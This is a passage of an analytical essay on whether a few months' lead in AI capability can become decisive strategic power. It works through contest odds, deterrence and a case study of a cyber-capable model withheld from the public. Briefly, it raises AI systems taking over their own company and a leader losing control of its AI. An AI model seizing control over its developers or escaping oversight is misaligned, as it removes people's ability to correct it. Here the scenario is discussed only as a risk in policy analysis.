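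The leader could keep such a lead by hoarding its innovations. Everyone can use published ideas, but only the leader can also use its own secret ones. It can have more ideas to work with than any rival, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than spying and leaks. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also thought investors could support a secretive project for years.

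The historical comparison is rough. Germany's tanks would have needed far more fuel than Europe could easily have supplied in 1910. Better weapons also don't guarantee control, as the United States found in Afghanistan.

The argument also requires very fast progress if leads are short. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. A three-month lead, roughly the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in December 2026, would equal 30 years only if progress were 120 times as fast.

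### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem and explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time.

If a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, the leader is three years ahead. If the follower starts to gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

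Whether the leader gets those extra ideas depends on where the faster progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if each project speeds up entirely through its own secret ideas. If most new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks.

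| Source of a tenfold speed-up | Leader's lead in ideas | Leader's lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up yet | 300 | 3 years |
| Each project's own secret ideas | About 3,000 | 3 years |
| Public ideas | 300 | 0.3 years |

If domination takes as many ideas as the old pace would produce in 30 years, or 3,000 ideas in this example, the leader can dominate only if the speed-up comes from secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely research is spread.

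He did not rule one out. He thought that a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough, though he gave no calculation for this. He worried that a company might gain control of the US government through lobbying, activism and underhand methods rather than war, perhaps after its own AI systems had taken over the company.

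### Rivals who trade and rivals who unite

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had borrowed, doubted that hoarding would work. An AI project needs chips, energy and other companies' technology, and it has to sell something to pay for them. Companies that trade can use one another's private inventions for a fee. A company that keeps everything to itself earns less, so it can buy less computing power and falls behind. The leader's rivals don't need an alliance, because trade already lets them combine their strengths.

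Christiano added that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending. It would be more like a coalition of states than a company. Anthropic's sales of $68 billion a year are less than a thousandth of the world's output.

A company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works. AI developers do this when they let customers send questions to a model but keep its trained parameters private. This weakens the trade-off between secrecy and income, although rivals can still train their own models on the model's answers.

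Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates. He disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about companies.

Rivals can also unite deliberately, and a highly decisive contest then works against the leader. Suppose a leader is 30% stronger than each of three rivals, and decisiveness is 10. The leader would beat any one of them 93% of the time, but if the three combined all their strength, the leader would win only about once in 4,300 contests. Chips, money and weapons can be pooled like this, but combining three weaker AI models doesn't necessarily produce a strong one.

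### Why one step ahead may not be enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that an actor with very advanced AI could dominate a rival that has today's AI, but question whether it could dominate a rival that is only slightly behind.

If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, people who want their country to race for AGI seem to assume that some level will beat every level below it, including the one immediately below. But a decisive advantage may depend on the size of the lead, so that a country needs, for example, level 30 to beat a rival at level 15. In that case, a leader that is never more than two levels ahead would never gain a decisive advantage, however advanced its AI becomes.

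Which assumption is right depends on how decisive the contest is. Suppose each level makes a country 10% stronger. If decisiveness is 2, a one-level lead gives it a 55% chance of winning, and a 15-level lead gives it a 95% chance. If decisiveness is 50, a one-level lead gives it a 99% chance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would decide a war. Drawing on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier technologies, they argue that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has improved comparatively slowly, so a leader in software might still take years to build enough weapons. Numbers matter even more where Lanchester's square law applies.

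The second reason is nuclear deterrence. To dominate a nuclear power, a country must be almost certain of preventing retaliation. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.995% per warhead. A small improvement in the attacker's success rate therefore helps little unless that rate was already close to 100%.

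Deterrence may still weaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves warn that AI could help locate submarines and missiles, or disable the systems that command them. One successful attack on a command system could stop many warheads at once, so failures would no longer be independent. Fear of such an attack might also lead a country to launch its own weapons early.

Rivals might also steal the leader's model, or sabotage or bomb its data centres, before it gets far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level can stop the most capable states. An intelligence explosion could open a large gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

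They call these arguments inconclusive, but use them to lower the payoff for racing alone in a simple game between two countries. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it now gets 3 instead of 4, and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On these numbers, though, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

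### Routes that need less time or fewer weapons

A cyber operation doesn't need new factories, because a developer can run many copies of its AI on computers it already has. A developer with a lead might use those copies to disable a rival's data centres or command systems. But defenders can repair a flaw once they find it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states with advanced cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage during wars. That record mostly predates AI that can carry out attacks by itself, so it is weak evidence of what such AI could do.

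In the RAND model, a capability lead becomes strategic power through faster economic growth. This route takes much longer, so a rival has years to copy the leader's technology or restrict its access to chips.

Control of infrastructure could also bring power. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries all depended on one developer's AI, whoever could withdraw it would have leverage over that country. That leverage is weaker if customers can switch to another model, and the developer's own government, rather than the developer, may decide whether to withdraw the AI.

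A useful test is whether the leader can turn its lead into a lasting advantage before rivals catch up or fix the weakness. The table applies this test to a seven-month lead.

| Route | Time needed | Is seven months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Perhaps weeks or months | Possibly, if defenders are slow |
| Building a data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years | No |
| Hundredfold income gap | About 10 years in RAND's faster simulations | Only if the lead keeps growing |
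| Dependence on the leader's AI | As long as customers take to adopt it | Only if they then find it hard to leave |

The test can mislead in two ways. A short lead may be enough if its effects are irreversible, just as a firm can win a patent by being one day ahead. A rival may also take longer to respond than to catch up, because it first has to notice what the leader is doing.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

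Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The model was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the same trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was four or five months. Some people saw no gap between the two, partly because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

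The practical advantage is harder to measure. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding flaws had also risen. Claude Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones. Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

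Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but still thinks it crossed a threshold at which AI hacking became frightening.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations had access at first, and they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company added about 150 more organisations.

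Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would soon spread. Other leading companies made similar announcements, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. By October, the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tests. It was therefore close to the closed models of March and April, though this doesn't show that it had caught up with Mythos Preview.

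The lead gave Anthropic some bargaining power. The company had refused to let the military use its software without conditions (The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026), and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Yet by mid-April officials were negotiating for access to the company's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two weeks later, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

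But Anthropic could not freely choose its customers. The White House opposed its plan to give about 70 more companies access, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). It went ahead with the larger expansion in June only after weeks of work with the government and its partners.

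Ten days after that expansion, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Customers had come to depend on the models, but the government, rather than Anthropic, was using that dependence.

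So a lead of several months brought Anthropic attention and a stronger negotiating position, but no evident power to make anyone obey it. The company was trying to get the flaws repaired. An owner that kept thousands of serious flaws secret would have had a temporary way into many organisations' systems, and we can't tell from the Mythos episode how much power that would have brought.

### How governments act on a lead

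The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, considers the June order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. The government also uses less public means. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, examines models before their release and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

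In December 2026, news reports revealed that the NSA had asked developers to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages and payments secure. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption in general use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

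VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. According to 杨 (2026), *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*, a Chinese account of the Reuters story, Reuters' sources said all three had, with Anthropic stopping in October and Google in November. The NSA is also considering longer-lasting limits, including security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work and measures to stop commercial users from using AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. It is unclear whether these would be compulsory.

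Such controls limit a developer's power but may increase the government's. A state that directs the leading developer can combine better AI with an army, spies and nuclear weapons. Such a state is much closer to the kind of major power Christiano thought could pull ahead.

The controls can also shorten a country's lead. One estimate in 杨's account puts Chinese models 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic had by then paused its cryptography research for nearly two months. If Chinese developers kept working at the same pace, the pause could use up about two-thirds of a 90-day lead in that field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because nobody can monopolise mathematical discoveries.

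Recent experience supports Soghoian. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, so neither company's secrecy had kept the other from making such discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. A country that learned to exploit the weaknesses first could read new messages only until its targets also switched to the newer standards, although it could still decode older messages it had recorded.

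## Judging a particular lead with a worked case

The NSA's request to pause cryptography research raised several questions. How soon would Chinese developers find the same weaknesses? How quickly would targets change their encryption? Would the government let an American company use what it had found? Most leads raise a similar mix of questions, and it helps to answer them in a fixed order, because the later answers depend on numbers and time limits from the earlier ones.

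### Eight questions in order

| Question | Sign of a large gap | Sign of a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lead in? | The leader is clearly ahead at the task that decides the reward | It is ahead on a general index but level or behind at that task |
| How decisive is each contest? | Sides with a 20% advantage win at least 86% of the time (decisiveness of 10 or more) | They win 55% or less (decisiveness of 1 or below) |
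| Does the reward depend on rank? | Second place gets nothing, as in a patent race | Second place earns almost as much as first |
| Can one supplier serve everyone? | An extra customer costs almost nothing, and the leader has spare capacity | The leader is short of chips, or better quality costs more to supply |
| Does the market tip? | Each extra point of market share brings at least one more | Customers use several products at once or have varied tastes |
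| How soon do rivals catch up? | After the leader has won the prize or tied customers down | Before then |
| Does the lead feed itself? | Larger gaps tend to widen | Larger gaps tend to narrow |
| Who can block its use? | Nobody can act in time | A government, a supplier or a group of rivals can |

Two of these questions can each be decisive. If the leader is behind at the task that determines the reward, the rest of its lead is irrelevant. The other answers also hardly matter if a government can forbid the leader to use its advantage.

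An analyst has to weigh the remaining answers together. A patent race gives everything to the winner but may barely favour the leader, because luck strongly affects who makes the discovery. Catch-up time also means little until we know how long the prize takes to win. The analyst should therefore go through the list separately for each contest the leader is in.

### A developer three months ahead

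Suppose an AI developer is three months ahead of its closest rival. Formulas for contests need a ratio, not a length of time. One common choice is the ratio of the two developers' *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. A developer that learns to reach the same performance with half the computation has doubled its effective compute.

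If effective compute doubles every six months, a three-month lead is half a doubling. The leader then has 2^0.5, or 1.41, times its rival's effective compute. The leader's chance of winning a head-to-head contest is 59% at a decisiveness of 1, 67% at 2 and 97% at 10.

If the lead were in the number of drones, the leader would win with 71% of its force left under the square law and 29% under the linear law. These figures apply only if better software lets the leader bring more drones to the battle.

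Feedback then changes the lead. If the logarithm of the ratio grows at 0.5 a year, the leader has 2.6 times its rival's effective compute after two years. If the logarithm shrinks at 0.3 a year, the ratio falls to 1.2 over the same period. If the pace of progress stays the same, the leader would be about eight months ahead in the first case and less than two months ahead in the second.

In sales, several of the other answers point to a modest gap:

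- **Rank:** Customers don't all buy the top model. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 Arena points of the leader handled 70% of the OpenRouter traffic they could match to ratings. A model 150 points behind would win only 30% of votes against the leader.
- **Reach:** Rivals can still find chips. Epoch AI reports that the top developers leave a lot of the world's AI computing power unused, although OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole.
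- **Tipping:** Direct network effects between users of AI assistants seem weak.
- **Catch-up:** Followers need less computing power than the leader did. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute that studies risks from AI, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. After three months, a rival would need only 36% to 50% of what the leader used.

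The evidence on feedback is less clear. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both trends continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise by a third each year. Anthropic's faster growth could come from a lead that reinforces itself, but Anthropic spent only $433 million in 2023, and a company that starts small can grow quickly without being ahead.

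### Which inputs matter most

For a head-to-head contest, the whole calculation fits in one line:

leader's odds = 2^(decisiveness × months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

Doubling the lead therefore has the same effect as doubling decisiveness or halving the doubling time. An input matters more when its plausible range is wider. The table changes one input at a time from a baseline of a three-month lead, a six-month doubling time and a decisiveness of 2, which gives a 67% chance of winning.

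| Input | Range | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lead | 2 to 6 months | 61% to 80% |
| Growth of the logarithmic gap, over two years | −0.3 to 0.5 a year | 59% to 87% |
| Doubling time | 8 to 1.5 months | 63% to 94% |
| Decisiveness | 0.5 to 10 | 54% to 97% |

The range for the lead roughly matches the lags Raschka measured for open-weight models. The growth rates are the limits Sytsma used for a technology gap. For decisiveness, 0.5 is the estimate for troop numbers in past battles, while 10 is only an illustration of a steep contest. A reader who thinks 10 is too high for a particular contest has reason to give this input less weight.

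The length of the lead is the easiest of the four to measure, but it changes the answer least. Decisiveness has the largest effect on the answer and is also the least known, because there are few precedents for a struggle between two AI developers or their governments.

The 97% figure also assumes that the contest depends directly on effective compute. Suppose that 1% more effective compute makes a model only 0.1% better at the task, and that the contest has a decisiveness of 10 in task performance. Its decisiveness in effective compute is then 1, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 97% to 59%.

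The growth rate is uncertain in a different way, because we may not even know whether it is positive or negative. Sytsma simulated four stylised cases with the same six-month head start. All four followed the same path while the head start lasted, so no one could have distinguished them by measuring the gap early on. Afterwards, one returned to parity, one kept a limited gap and two diverged enormously.

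### Using a current estimate of the doubling time

A six-month doubling time is close to older estimates of software progress alone. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three such estimates, in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 6, 7.5 or 8 months. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho put software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The computing power used to train leading language models has also grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

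Together, these give growth of 50-fold a year, or one doubling every 2.1 months. The table shows the case at that rate, at the two ends of Ho's interval (10-fold and 250-fold in total), and at the original rate.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Three-month lead | Chance of winning at decisiveness 1, 2 and 10 | Force left, square law | Lead after two years, shrinking or growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
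| 4-fold (six-month doubling) | 1.41 | 59%, 67%, 97% | 71% | 1.2 or 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.78 | 64%, 76%, 99.7% | 83% | 1.4 or 4.8 |
| 50-fold | 2.66 | 73%, 88%, 99.99% | 93% | 1.7 or 14 |
| 250-fold | 3.98 | 80%, 94%, over 99.99% | 97% | 2.1 or 43 |

The current estimate makes a three-month lead look much more powerful, raising the leader's odds at a decisiveness of 2 from 2:1 to about 7:1. But the 50-fold row applies only if the rival is three months behind in both software and the size of its training runs. If the rival already trains with as much computing power as the leader, only the software lead counts, and the 10-fold row is the better guide. Ho also observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is another reason to look at the 10-fold row.

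Software and computing power are also hard to separate. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. So a developer with more chips can gain more from the same published idea, and software progress might slow if training runs stopped growing. But the experiment used very small models, and Ho warns against reading too much into one paper.

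MIRI's 60-fold figure does not belong in this table because it describes how much less computing power followers need to reach a level that already exists. Some of that reduction may come from distillation, and the usual accounts of distillation leave out the computing power used to train the stronger model.

The same lead looks smaller on other measures. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a three-month lead is 3.5 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval extends almost as far on either side of the score as a three-month lead, so one pair of scores is weak evidence that a developer is three months ahead.

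When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete. On that basis, a model with a three-month lead can complete tasks 1.6 times as long. The conversion is rough. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models lag by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, three months would correspond to 6 points, or tasks 2.3 times as long.

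The estimate of decisiveness has to use the same measure the analyst chooses for the lead. If the estimate is based on how often the model that can handle longer tasks has won in the past, the right input is the ratio of task lengths, and using 2.66 would exaggerate the leader's chances.

### Three common errors

The first error is to treat a benchmark lead as a lead in everything. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on its general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. If both scales advance by 14 points a year, Astra was about seven weeks ahead on the general index and eleven weeks behind on software engineering, which many business customers pay for.

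A company's new model can be worse than its earlier one at some things. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's Astra on simulated projects that would take weeks and found that its analysis was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Sol still presented its work better than any other model.

Such differences can last. After adjusting for overall quality, Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall quality would suggest. Most of the others moved between above and below average, so an analyst should check several quarters before calling a strength lasting.

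Another error is to count one mechanism twice. Effective compute already includes the computing power used in training, so an analyst who starts with a ratio of 2.66 shouldn't add a bonus for the leader's larger training runs. Chips for serving customers are a separate advantage. Sytsma avoids a similar mistake by letting a hardware lead affect deployment only when a hardware shortage limits deployment.

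Double counting is easiest to miss when progress speeds up. Suppose AI starts to accelerate research, and the doubling time falls from six months to three. The ratio produced by a three-month lead then rises from 1.41 to 2, which doubles its logarithm. A growth rate of 0.5 a year would also double the logarithm in about 17 months. If the shorter doubling time and the growth rate describe the same acceleration, an analyst who applies both gets a ratio of 4 instead of the correct 2.

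People also ignore how rivals will respond. At a decisiveness of 10, a leader with a ratio of 1.41 beats a single rival 97% of the time. If two such rivals pool their strength, the leader wins 3% of the time. A rival acting alone could also cancel the lead by increasing its effective compute by 41%, or by 166% under the current estimate. Renting chips from other companies would be the quickest way to do this, since building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years.

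A response can matter even if it only delays a large gap. In Sytsma's simulations, medium-strength denial that failed to prevent a hundredfold income gap delayed it by an average of 4.9 years when technology leads faded on their own, and by 0.9 years when they were self-reinforcing. Only the longer delay would give a rival time to build a data centre that takes two years to complete.
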